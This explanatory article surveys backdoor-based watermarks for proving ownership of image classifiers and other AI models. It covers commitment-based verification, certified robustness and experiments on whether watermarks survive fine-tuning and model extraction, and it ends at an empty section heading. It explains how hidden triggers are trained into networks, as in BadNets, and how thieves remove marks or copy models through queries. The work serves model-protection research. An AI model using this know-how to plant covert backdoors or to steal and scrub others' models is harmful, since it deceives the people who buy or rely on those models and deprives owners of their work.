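# Backdoor-based watermarks for proving ownership of AI models, and whether they survive extraction

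## What a trigger-based watermark is and how a model gets copied

A backdoor watermark is a secret behaviour that the developer of an AI model (the owner) trains into it to recognise copies later. The owner picks some unusual inputs, assigns each an unusual answer, and trains the model to give those answers. The model works normally for everybody else. If a rival later offers a suspiciously similar service, the owner sends it the secret inputs. An independently built model is unlikely to return the strange answers, so one that does is probably a copy.

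Owners want such a test because a model is expensive to train and costs almost nothing to copy. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the public repository Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. In the other case, the team behind the model Llama3-V withdrew it after acknowledging that they had built it from another group's open model without giving credit. Watermarks are meant to help owners prove copying when nobody admits it.

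### Classifiers and their spare capacity

Much of the early research on these watermarks used image classifiers, which also make the idea easiest to understand. A classifier takes an input, such as a picture, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. The classifier computes these scores through a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. There can be millions of them.

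Training sets the weights. The developer collects examples $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with their correct labels $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and a training program adjusts the weights $\Theta$ step by step to make this sum small:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the classifier's output for an example, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the output moves away from the correct label. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, an ordinary network trained this way classifies more than 99% of new digits correctly.

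Large networks are usually over-parameterized, meaning they have far more weights than their task requires. This lets a network memorise extra pairings of input and answer that are unrelated to its task, with little effect on how well it performs that task. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, call this spare room "unused model capacity", and a trigger-based watermark is stored there.

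### How a backdoor works

Suppose the developer of a digit classifier takes some pictures of a "1", paints a small white square in a corner of each, labels them "7", and mixes them into the training set. The plain pictures of a "1" keep their correct label. Only the square separates the two groups, so the network reduces its loss on both by learning to associate the square with the label "7". After training, it still classifies a plain "1" as a "1", but it classifies a "1" with the square as a "7". The square is called the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor.

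Backdoors were first studied as a threat. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worried that a company hired to train a model could return one with a hidden fault. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an MNIST digit, and they tested all 90 pairs of true digit and false label, such as a "1" labelled "7". On ordinary digits, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, so a buyer who tested only on those digits would not notice the backdoor. On digits with the bright pixel, the networks failed to give the planted label at most 0.09% of the time.

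Those same properties are useful to an owner who wants a hidden mark. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed planting a backdoor on purpose as evidence of ownership. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), usually cited as Zhang et al., made a similar proposal.

The trigger should not make an input look like the class the owner wants the model to output. Jia and colleagues point out that a horizontal line near the top of a "1" would be a poor choice because it makes the "1" look like a "7". An independently trained classifier might then also answer "7", and the owner would accuse an innocent party. A white square in the corner makes no digit look like another. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had taken a related precaution by checking that the corner they used was dark in all the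 ordinary images.

### From trigger set to accusation

The owner first creates a trigger set, a secret list of trigger inputs with a chosen answer for each. Adi and colleagues write it as a pair $(T, T_L)$, where $T$ is the set of inputs and $T_L(x)$ is the label assigned to input $x$. This label must differ from the true one. Their trigger set contained 100 images.

Next the owner embeds the watermark by training the model on the trigger set alongside the ordinary data. The owner can do this when first training the model, or afterwards by training the finished model a little further on the triggers. The second option is usually faster.

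Some owners then publish or sell the model's weights, which gives anyone who holds them white-box access. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs and receive answers through a programming interface (API), which gives those customers black-box access.

When a suspect model appears, the owner sends it the $n$ trigger inputs and counts how often it returns the planted answer. That share is the watermark success rate:

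$$s = \frac{\text{number of triggers answered with the planted label}}{n}$$

If $s$ reaches the threshold that the watermarking scheme sets, the owner declares the suspect model a copy. The owner needs only black-box access, which matters because a thief who runs a stolen model as a paid service is unlikely to reveal its weights.

The threshold depends on how often an unmarked model, one trained with no access to the watermarked one, would give the planted label for the same inputs. A model guessing at random among ten classes would do so about 10% of the time, so the threshold has to be higher than that, though it can be well below 100%. Jia and colleagues used random guessing as their estimate for unmarked models and calculated that an owner would need only about 30 queries to claim ownership with 95% confidence if the suspect model's success rate was above 23%. The number of queries rises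 steeply as the success rate approaches chance. The calculation depends on the estimate for unmarked models, which an owner can get wrong. Adi and colleagues also formalized the procedure as three algorithms, which generate keys, mark a model and verify the mark.

### Three kinds of trigger

Molloy, Zhang and colleagues described three ways to make triggers that recur in later studies. Four of these researchers also set out the methods in an IBM patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), whose examples use a classifier of everyday objects.

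In the added-content method, the owner stamps a meaningful mark on ordinary training images. In the patent's example, the owner stamps the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and labels them "airplane". The model still labels unstamped cars as cars. The white square on the "1" is another example of this method.

To use noise as the trigger, the owner overlays the images with random speckle drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A person looking at such an image would have trouble telling the watermark from ordinary interference. According to the patent by Gu and colleagues, the network may memorise one specific speckle pattern, or it may generalise and return the planted label for any noise of that type.

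Images unrelated to the model's task can serve as triggers without a stamp. The owner gives them all one of the model's labels, so that an object classifier learns to classify a handwritten "1" as an airplane. The choice of images is hard for a thief to guess because the supply of unrelated subjects is practically endless. The abstract pictures in Adi and colleagues' trigger set are similar, except that different pictures carry different labels.

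Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* that a logo or noise pattern works on any picture, so the owner can stamp it on new images at the time of the test. Adi and colleagues' abstract images are a fixed set, so the owner has to test with the same images used in training. Guo and Potkonjak (2019) warn in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* that making a pattern more prominent makes it more likely to trigger the planted answer in unmarked networks, while a fainter pattern gives a less robust watermark.

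### Two ways to copy a model

A thief can copy a model by taking its weights. An insider may leak them, an intruder may steal them, or a paying customer may pass them on in breach of the licence. The thief then has the original network, including its backdoor, so the owner's triggers will work on it unless the thief changes it. Thieves often do this by fine-tuning, which means training the network further from its existing weights. Fine-tuning adapts the network to a new purpose and may also weaken the watermark.

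The other method, extraction, does not use the original model's weights. The thief sends the model a large number of inputs, records its answers, and trains a new network, the extracted copy, on the pairs. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, define extraction as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries. It is a hostile use of distillation, a standard method in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", often to get a smaller model that does the same job. Extraction can be cheap. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey and test of watermarks for image classifiers, cite earlier work that copied BERT, a large language model of its day, for a fraction of the cost of retraining it.

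Extraction is harder for a watermark to survive because the new network starts without any of the owner's weights and learns only from the answers the thief collected from the owner's model. The thief does not know the triggers and has no reason to send pictures with a white square in the corner, so the collected answers may not include any of the planted ones.

An owner also can't easily prevent extraction, because a thief's queries may look just like an honest customer's. The owner can return less detail, such as a label without scores, or add noise to the answers, but Jia and colleagues note that such measures make the service worse for legitimate users too. The remaining option is to detect the theft afterward, and a watermark helps with that only if it carries over to the extracted copy.

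### Other things called watermarks

*Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early watermark stored in a network's parameters. The owner embeds it during training, and it remained complete after 65% of the parameters were removed. Reading it requires white-box access to the suspect model, so it is of little help against a copy that runs behind an API.

Watermarks on generated content have a different purpose. They add a faint statistical pattern to the text or images a model produces, so that a detector can later recognise the output as machine-made. *SEAL* (2025), which proposes an ownership watermark for language models, says these watermarks do not protect the model itself.

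Xu and colleagues explain that "fingerprint" used to mean a natural trait of a model, but that papers on language models increasingly use the word for planted triggers and responses as well. In those papers, a fingerprint is often a backdoor watermark.

### What a watermark has to achieve

Lukas and colleagues list the requirements for an ideal watermark, and four of them matter most for the evidence on backdoor watermarks.

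Fidelity means that the marked model performs its ordinary task almost as well as it would without the mark. Any accuracy lost because of the mark is called the embedding loss.

Capacity is the amount of information the watermark carries. A zero-bit watermark shows only that a mark is present. Lukas and colleagues classify all three designs by Molloy, Zhang and colleagues as zero-bit. A multi-bit watermark encodes a message, such as one identifying the customer who received a particular copy.

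Integrity means that unmarked models fail the test. One that passes by chance, or because the owner chose the triggers badly, is a false positive. A dishonest accuser can also make a false claim by deliberately crafting triggers so that somebody else's independent model passes. Without the integrity requirement, a test could detect every stolen model simply by labeling all models as copies, so a positive result would not be evidence of theft.

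A watermark is robust if copies of the model keep it. The term is ambiguous, because a watermark can survive fine-tuning of stolen weights and still be absent from an extracted copy. Lukas and colleagues examined eleven schemes whose designers had claimed robustness, and found that most of these designers had not specified whether the claim covered extraction.

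## What the definitions and proofs guarantee

Adi and colleagues formally defined backdoor watermarks and proved that a scheme that meets the definition has the properties an owner wants, as long as the backdoor is hard to remove. Their proof covers thieves who alter a stolen model in far less time than it takes to train one, but not thieves who train a new model on the original's answers. Later researchers proved stronger guarantees for models whose weights have been altered, and one group proved a theorem about extraction, though for a test that uses no triggers.

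### Keys and commitments

The trigger test alone does not prevent false claims. An honest owner needs to show that the triggers existed before the dispute without revealing them. A cryptographic tool called a commitment makes this possible.

To commit to a value $x$, the owner draws a random string $r$ and computes a code $c = \mathrm{Com}(x, r)$, for example with a cryptographic hash function. The owner publishes $c$ and keeps $x$ and $r$ secret. The owner can later open the commitment by revealing $x$ and $r$, and anyone can check that they produce $c$. The commitment is *hiding* if nobody can learn anything about $x$ from $c$. It is *binding* if the owner cannot find a different value that produces the same $c$.

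The scheme by Adi and colleagues consists of three algorithms:

1. **KeyGen** picks $n$ trigger inputs, gives each a wrong label, and commits separately to every input and every label. The triggers, labels and random strings make up the secret marking key. The $2n$ commitments make up the verification key, which the owner publishes.
2. **Mark** trains the backdoor into a model and returns the marked model.
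3. **Verify** takes both keys and a suspect model. It checks that every label in the trigger set really is wrong, that every commitment opens correctly, and that the model gives the planted label on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the triggers. If everything passes, the suspect model counts as a copy.

The check for wrong labels is needed because any accurate model would match correct ones. The commitments would prove nothing if the owner could publish the verification key after seeing the suspect model, so Adi and colleagues suggest posting the key on a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain.

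The same $\varepsilon$ is also the error rate that the definitions allow a model on its ordinary task. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and there are 100 triggers, the suspect model must give the planted label for at least 95 of them to pass Verify. This is much stricter than the statistical test described earlier. A ten-class model that gave the planted label for half the triggers would look very suspicious under that test but would still fail Verify.

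### Four properties and their proofs

The theorem assumes a secure commitment scheme, a sufficiently strong backdoor, a very large space of possible inputs and attackers with limited running time. It rules out an attack in the sense that the attack's chance of success shrinks towards zero faster than the inverse of any polynomial in $n$, the number of triggers.

A scheme is *functionality-preserving* if it meets the fidelity requirement. This property follows almost directly from the definition of a backdoor, which requires the marked model to stay accurate on everything outside the trigger set. The triggers are a vanishingly small share of all possible inputs.

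*Non-trivial ownership* means that an attacker who knows the method cannot prepare keys in advance and use them to claim a model they have never seen. Binding forces the attacker to fix the inputs and their wrong labels beforehand. If the inputs are meaningful pictures, an accurate model gives most of them their true labels, which don't match the attacker's. If the inputs are meaningless, such as abstract images, the proof assumes that a model assigns labels at random. In both cases, the attacker falls well short of the required success rate. However, real networks may not label strange inputs at random, and only tests on unmarked models can show how far their labels are from random.

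*Unforgeability* means that an attacker who has read the published verification key, but does not know the secret triggers, cannot use the key to claim the model. To pass Verify, the attacker would have to open the owner's commitments. Because the commitments hide their contents, the attacker would almost certainly open at least one to a value the owner never committed to, which the binding property prevents.

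*Unremovability*, the property relevant to copying, means that an attacker who knows the method and the verification key cannot produce an equally accurate model that fails Verify. The proof needs a further assumption about the backdoor, which Adi and colleagues call persistency.

### Why extraction falls outside the proof

Suppose an algorithm takes a marked model and, within time $t$, returns an accurate model without the backdoor. Under persistency, the same algorithm would return an accurate model in the same time from any starting point, even a useless network, so having the marked model gave the attacker no advantage.

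The proof then proceeds by contradiction. Suppose an attacker who has the marked model and the published commitments can remove the watermark in a time $t$ much shorter than training takes. Replacing one commitment with a commitment to an unrelated trigger hardly changes the attacker's results, because commitments hide their contents. Repeating the swap for every commitment shows that the attacker does equally well with a verification key unrelated to the model, so the key doesn't help. By persistency, the attacker could then have started from a useless network and reached an accurate one in time $t$. But by assumption, nobody can train an accurate model that fast, so no such attacker exists.

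These guarantees all depend on $t$ being short. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can always train a new model from scratch, and that an attacker with unlimited computing power and correctly labelled data will always succeed. Their definition deliberately excludes this case.

Extraction is close to the case the proof leaves out, because it also trains a new network. If training that network takes about as long as ordinary training, the assumption about $t$ fails and the proof reaches no contradiction.

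Extraction might also be faster than ordinary training, because a new network can learn more from a model's scores than from labels alone. The theorem would still not help. Copying a useless model produces a useless copy, so the thief's procedure would succeed on the marked model and fail on an arbitrary one. A fast extraction that removed the backdoor would therefore only prove that the backdoor was never persistent.

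Persistency is also hard to establish for a particular network. Adi and colleagues assumed it in their theorem, then tested experimentally how well their own watermark survived fine-tuning.

### Proving ownership more than once

Verify takes the secret triggers as input, so whoever runs it learns them. A dishonest party who has seen the triggers can retrain the stolen model to answer them normally, after which the watermark can no longer be used to prove ownership. Adi and colleagues call such a scheme privately verifiable and consider it adequate for a court case, where the owner can show the triggers to a judge who will keep them secret.

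An owner who expects a few disputes can plant several trigger sets and reveal a new one each time. The number is limited because each additional set uses some of the model's capacity and eventually makes it less accurate. For an unlimited number of disputes, Adi and colleagues sketch a publicly verifiable version based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. The owner would prove that they know triggers matching the published commitments and that the suspect model gives the planted labels on nearly all of them.

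Such a proof cannot include Verify's check that the labels are wrong, which for pictures requires a person to look at them. The solution is cut-and-choose, in which the owner commits to about $4n$ triggers and then opens a randomly chosen half so that anyone can inspect those labels. Each correctly labelled input that a cheating owner slipped in has a one-in-two chance of being opened. Except with negligible probability, the owner therefore cannot hide more than $n$ of them among the roughly $2n$ unopened triggers, so at least half of the unopened triggers must be properly mislabelled. The owner plants only the unopened triggers in the model.

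The owner can compute the choice of half by hashing the commitments, without a live verifier. The owner then cannot pick a convenient half, and anyone can repeat the calculation. This weakens the guarantee by raising the error allowance from $\varepsilon$ to about $2\varepsilon$, although a larger trigger set brings it back down.

The zero-knowledge proof includes a computation of the suspect model's answers, so both sides need that model's weights. If the suspect model runs behind an API, the owner has to send the triggers openly, and the API's operator can record them. Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of the proof as an open problem.

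### Certified watermarks

In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) replaced the assumption of persistency with a guarantee that an owner can calculate for a particular network. They wanted to end a cycle in which researchers proposed a watermark, others removed it, and somebody proposed a stronger one. The guarantee depends on how far a thief moves the weights, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

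Let $f(\theta)$ be the watermark success rate of a network with weights $\theta$. This rate can drop suddenly when the weights change, which makes it hard to bound. Bansal and colleagues therefore smooth it. The verifier adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights, measures the success rate, repeats this many times, and takes the median, $h_{50\%}(\theta)$. For every change $\delta$ to the weights that is shorter than a radius $R$, they prove that

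$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \;\ge\; h_{p}(\theta), \qquad p = \Phi(-R/\sigma)$$

Here $h_p(\theta)$ is the success rate at the $p$-th percentile among noisy versions of the original model, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and $R = 1$, $p$ is about 16%. So if 84% of the noisy versions of the original have a success rate of at least 51%, a thief who moves the weights by less than 1 cannot bring the median success rate below 51%. This is because the noisy versions of the thief's model overlap heavily with those of the owner's, so the two groups cannot behave completely differently.

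To make the guarantee useful, the owner also adds noise to the weights while training on the triggers, so that the backdoor holds throughout the surrounding region. Bansal and colleagues tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated each certificate from 10,000 noise samples, so it holds with high statistical confidence, short of certainty. For triggers with text stamped on them, Bansal and colleagues could guarantee these success rates:

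| Radius $R$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |

More noise during training extends the radius but lowers the model's ordinary accuracy. With $\sigma = 1.2$, the guaranteed rate on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 rose from 51% to 98%.

A radius of 1 is small compared with how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights. Bansal and colleagues concluded that there is no point in certifying a larger radius, because moving the weights by 1.8 in the most damaging direction cuts accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.4%, which is worse than guessing. But a thief does not move the weights in that direction. In the paper's measurements, one pass of fine-tuning on the CIFAR-10 training data moved the weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by 19.93 at a rate ten times higher. Bansal and colleagues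 estimated that a thief leaves the certified region in less than half a pass. A stolen model can be well outside that region and still be useful, and the owner then has to rely on experiments.

The certificate also requires white-box access, because the verifier adds noise to the suspect model's weights. The owner can still test the model by sending the triggers to an API, but the guarantee does not apply to that test.

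An extracted copy is much further away. In *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024) measured the $\ell_2$ distance between a network and copies extracted from it with the same architecture. It was about 45 to 55 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and about 82 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Their networks were larger than those of Bansal and colleagues, so these distances are not directly comparable with the radius of about 1, but they are far larger. If the thief chooses a different architecture, the distance is undefined. Bansal and colleagues state that their method does not resist distillation from scratch. Where they report that the watermark survived "distillation", the attacker had started from the stolen weights.

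Pautov and colleagues tried to make probability arguments apply more closely to extraction. They create many stand-ins for stolen models by adding random noise to the owner's weights, and keep only the triggers on which all the stand-ins agree with the original. They analyse how likely such a trigger set is to work on other models from the same region. The widest region they tried, with a radius of 40, did not reach the nearest extracted copies they measured, so their evidence that the triggers carry over to real extracted copies is experimental.

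*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates to text-to-image models and tests the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The watermark has no trigger. The owner keeps a private copy of the original model and uses it as a classifier for two ordinary prompts, "cat" and "dog", then trains the released model so that its pictures look normal to people but steer the private classifier towards the wrong label.

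To test a suspect model, a verifier adds noise to its weights, generates pictures, and counts how often the private classifier returns the owner's chosen label. The verifier does the same with an unmarked reference model and compares the two rates with a statistical test. One theorem gives the rate the suspect model must exceed, given an upper limit on the reference model's rate. Another gives a radius within which no change to the weights can bring a marked model below that rate.

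Qi and colleagues put more noise into the layers that fine-tuning changes most. This raised the certified radius to 1.48, from 0.81 with equal noise in every layer. These radii are scaled to the noise, so they are not comparable with those of Bansal and colleagues. The verifier again needs the suspect model's weights. The certificate would not apply if a thief trained a new generator on the marked model's pictures, because the new generator's weights would be unrelated to the marked model's.

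### Theorems that reach extraction

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) states the removal problem in a form that covers extracted copies as well as altered weights. Given a marked network, a region of ordinary inputs, and a list of triggers outside that region, the problem is to decide whether another network with at most $s$ nodes gives the same output on every ordinary input and a different output on at least one trigger. The size limit is essential because a large enough network could handle the triggers as special cases.

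Wurm proved that, if the weights have limited precision, this question belongs to a complexity class called $\Sigma_2^P$. Problems in this class involve deciding whether something exists that passes a test on every possible input, and they are probably harder than those in the better-known class NP. In practice, each failed removal attempt rules out only one candidate network, so even after many failures, owners can't be sure that another attempt wouldn't succeed.

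The formal question makes removing a watermark harder than in a real dispute in one way and easier in another. Wurm requires the replacement to match the original exactly on ordinary inputs, while a thief would accept small differences. But Wurm also counts the watermark as removed if a single trigger fails, and an owner's test can tolerate many failures.

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proved a guarantee for extraction itself. Its test compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes before it gives its answer. The owner adds Gaussian noise to the protected model's embeddings, then runs a set $V$ of ordinary inputs through both the protected model and the suspect model. From the two sets of embeddings, the owner estimates the mutual information $\hat I$, which measures how much one set reveals about the other. If $\hat I$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the suspect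 model counts as extracted.

Their theorem limits the chance of error in both directions. For an extracted copy whose true mutual information with the protected model is $I$, the chance of missing it is at most

$$\Pr[\hat I \le \tau] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,|V|\,(I-\tau)^2}{C^2}\right)$$

where $C$ reflects how much a single input can change the estimate. The bound shrinks quickly as the owner tests more inputs. However, the proof assumes that $I$ is greater than $\tau$, which means that the copy already resembles the original closely enough to be caught. The bound on false alarms likewise assumes that an independent model falls below the threshold. So the theorem controls the error in the measurement, and whether extraction really passes on the resemblance remains a question for experiments.

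In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the test perfectly separated extracted models from independent ones for all four network designs. But they define an independent model as one trained on unrelated data, and a rival who honestly trained on similar data might be harder to clear. The test also needs the suspect model's embeddings, which an API that returns only labels does not provide.

A similar theorem for triggers would have to rule out the case where a marked and an unmarked model give identical answers to every query a thief sends. In that case, the thief collects the same training data from both models. The two extracted copies will then be the same, apart from random variation in training, and no one can tell which original either copy came from. A watermark can therefore carry over to an extracted copy only if the thief happens to send some triggers, or if planting the watermark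 changed the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

Jia and colleagues illustrated the problem with a tiny network that takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which in ordinary use lie between 0 and 1. They watermarked it to output 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$. A thief who samples ordinary inputs never sends $-1$, so the collected answers contain no sign of the rule and the copy does not learn it. Jia and colleagues chose the weights so that the same neuron served both the ordinary task and the watermark, but the watermark still did not transfer to the copy because the answers to ordinary inputs did not depend on it.

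*Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (2024) also points out that nothing guarantees an extracted copy will predict the planted labels on the trigger set, especially when those labels have no connection with the images. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tests this directly on classifiers that encode each input as a very long vector, and on ordinary neural networks for comparison. On all four datasets, the extracted copies agreed closely with the originals on the ordinary task but matched the planted labels only as often as expected by chance.

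The definitions still allow for a watermark that survives extraction. A functionality-preserving watermark has to keep the model's accuracy about the same, but it may change individual answers and scores. If those changes are related to the triggers, the responses to a thief's ordinary queries can contain traces of the watermark, and a thief who records full scores will collect more of them than one who records only labels.

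## Experiments with ordinary triggers on copied weights and extracted copies

With an ordinary trigger set, the owner mixes the triggers into the training data and does nothing further to help the watermark pass to an extracted copy. In most experiments, this kind of watermark survives moderate changes to stolen weights but does not appear in a copy trained on the model's answers.

### Fine-tuning a stolen model

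Adi and colleagues obtained some of the most favourable results. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, and gave each of their 100 trigger images, which were abstract pictures, a randomly chosen label. Each update to the weights during training used 100 ordinary pictures and two triggers. The marked networks gave the planted label for all 100 triggers. Unmarked networks matched 7 of the planted labels on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Both results are close to what random guessing would produce.

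They then fine-tuned the marked networks as a thief might, using as many examples and passes through the data as in the original training. They tried four procedures, adjusting either the whole network or only its output layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. For each option, they either kept the output layer's existing weights or first replaced them with random ones.

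Networks that had learned the triggers from the start of training kept roughly the same watermark success rate under all four procedures. Networks that had learned them only after ordinary training did no better, and in one case, on CIFAR-100, their success rate dropped sharply when the thief reset the output layer and retrained every layer. A watermark added to a finished model can therefore be weaker.

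This difference could help an owner in a dispute with a thief who plants a second trigger set in a stolen model and claims to have made it. Adi and colleagues simulated this by adding 100 new trigger images to a network that had learned the original ones from the start. After further fine-tuning, the network gave the original planted labels slightly more reliably than before, while its success rate on the new set fell steeply. A thief can only add triggers to a finished model, so the thief's watermark is more likely to fade.

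The thief's watermark may still survive well enough to put ownership in dispute. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, neural networks that received a second set of 50 triggers still matched at least 49 of the owner's 50 on average. They also matched between 19 and 32 of the thief's, enough for both parties to pass the ownership test. The owner would then need a time-stamped commitment to show whose triggers came first.

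Moving a stolen model to a new task damages the watermark more. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned marked networks for 20 passes on STL-10, another collection of labelled photographs. Afterwards, the network first trained on CIFAR-10 matched 72% of the triggers, and the one first trained on CIFAR-100 matched 62%. They also marked a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. It still matched every trigger after more training on ImageNet, but only 24% after moving to CIFAR-10.

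None of these reduced rates would pass Adi and colleagues' Verify algorithm, but they are still strong statistical evidence. With a thousand classes, random guessing would match about one trigger in a thousand, so it would be very unlikely to produce 24 matches out of 100.

Retraining a network for a new task poses a harder problem, because the network usually gets a new output layer with different classes and so cannot return the planted labels. Adi and colleagues saved the original output layer and reattached it for the test. A real owner could do that only with access to the suspect model's inner layers, so these results do not apply to a model that runs behind an API.

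In all of these experiments, the thief started with the marked network's own weights. Adi and colleagues did not test extraction.

### Watermarks that fade and return

More recent tests suggest that even fine-tuning is a greater threat than those results implied. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of embedding a watermark. Three were Adi and colleagues' method, Bansal and colleagues' certified training, and the entangled watermark that Jia and colleagues designed to survive extraction. The other two were ROWBACK, which varies the layers it trains so that the watermark spreads through the whole network, and adversarial parametric perturbation (APP), which trains the watermark to hold when the weights change slightly.

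Ngo and colleagues marked ResNet-18 classifiers with all five methods. They also used three of them on a small vision transformer, a newer kind of classifier that divides a picture into patches and works out how they relate. Each network learned 200 triggers of one type:

- ordinary pictures with added noise
- ordinary pictures with text stamped on them
- unrelated photographs of house numbers
- pictures with small, calculated changes of the kind that fool classifiers

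The simulated thief then fine-tuned the network for 50 passes over CIFAR-10 images that the owner had not trained on. Ngo and colleagues repeated this at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

The watermark success rate declined for all five methods. In most cases it fell furthest for ROWBACK, and no method was consistently the best across trigger types and learning rates. With noise triggers, the rate fluctuated sharply even at the lowest learning rate. The two studies trained their networks differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, an owner cannot assume that a watermark will survive fine-tuning just because it did in Adi and colleagues' tests.

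Triggers that all shared one label usually lasted longer than triggers with several labels. Ngo and colleagues suggest that varied labels use up more of the network's capacity and leave it fewer examples of each pairing to learn from. Adi and colleagues' random labels may therefore be less durable, although they make it easier to calculate how often an unmarked model would match by chance.

The lost behaviour sometimes came back when Ngo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned networks for 30 passes on the owner's original training pictures, without any triggers. In some cases, the success rate returned to 100%. Recovery was clearest for the house-number photographs and weakest for pictures with stamped text, for which the rate sometimes fell further.

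They compare training to rolling downhill into a valley, where the weights at the bottom work well on both the ordinary pictures and the triggers. Mild fine-tuning pushes the weights partway up the side, and retraining on the original pictures lets them roll back down. If fine-tuning has pushed them over the ridge into another valley, the watermark does not return. Ngo and colleagues plotted the approximate path of the weights and found that it usually turned sharply during retraining, towards weights with fewer errors on the triggers. They think the watermark recovers badly when the triggers are stamped pictures because these look so much like ordinary ones that further training on ordinary pictures keeps disturbing what the network learned about the triggers.

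An owner could use this to revive a faded watermark, but only if somebody can retrain the suspect model. Ngo and colleagues suggest using the thief's fine-tuning service, if there is one, or asking a neutral party to do the retraining. They reason that only a model that once carried the watermark would regain it. A court would probably want that assumption tested on unmarked models before relying on it.

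### Why an extracted copy does not learn the trigger

Jia and colleagues worked through their two-input example in enough detail to show where extraction loses the watermark.

The ordinary task is to output 1 if $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise, for inputs between 0 and 1. The watermark makes the network output 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$. The marked network computes

$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1\big)$$

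Each $R$ is a neuron that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A result above 0.5 counts as an output of 1.

For ordinary inputs, nothing inside an $R$ is negative, so the formula simplifies to $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. This is above 0.5 exactly when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, so the network does its ordinary task correctly. When $x_2 = -1$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the third outputs 1, which leaves $\sigma(x_1)$. This is above 0.5 for every positive $x_1$, so the watermark works too.

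A thief now collects the marked network's answers to ordinary inputs and trains a copy with the same structure. Jia and colleagues give the result as

$$y = \sigma\big(0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1\big)$$

On ordinary inputs, the copy is very close to the original. For $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.7$, the original gives 0.62 and the copy gives 0.63. But at $x_2 = -1$, the copy gives $\sigma(0.96x_1 - 1)$, which is largest at $x_1 = 1$, where it equals $\sigma(-0.04)$, or about 0.49. The copy therefore outputs 0 for every trigger, while the original outputs 1.

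The two networks differ because of how the original behaves when $x_2$ is below 0. Its second neuron switches off there, but its third stays on until $x_2$ reaches $-2$, and the watermark depends on that gap. Between 0 and 1, both neurons are on and together act like a single neuron responding to $x_2$. Many different networks would fit the thief's data equally well but give different outputs at $x_2 = -1$, and the data provides no reason to prefer the one with the watermark.

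The same reasoning applies to images. Ordinary photographs are a tiny fraction of the images a grid of pixels could show, and the owner chooses triggers outside that fraction. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) write in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* that a student distilled on ordinary inputs "is not trained to reproduce" a trigger-set watermark.

Jia and colleagues also looked for signs that a real network had learned the trigger separately from its main task. They trained a small digit classifier with 32 neurons in its hidden layer, using a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner as the trigger. They recorded how often each neuron fired for ordinary digits and for digits with the square. The two kinds of picture activated different neurons, and the square activated fewer, probably because a square is easier to recognise than a handwritten digit. They found the same pattern in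 a deeper network.

Jia and colleagues concluded that the marked network was roughly two smaller networks, one for digits and one for the square. A thief who sends only ordinary digits mostly activates the digit part. However, the watermark can fail to carry over to the copy even without separate neurons, as happens with the two-input network.

### How much of the watermark survives extraction

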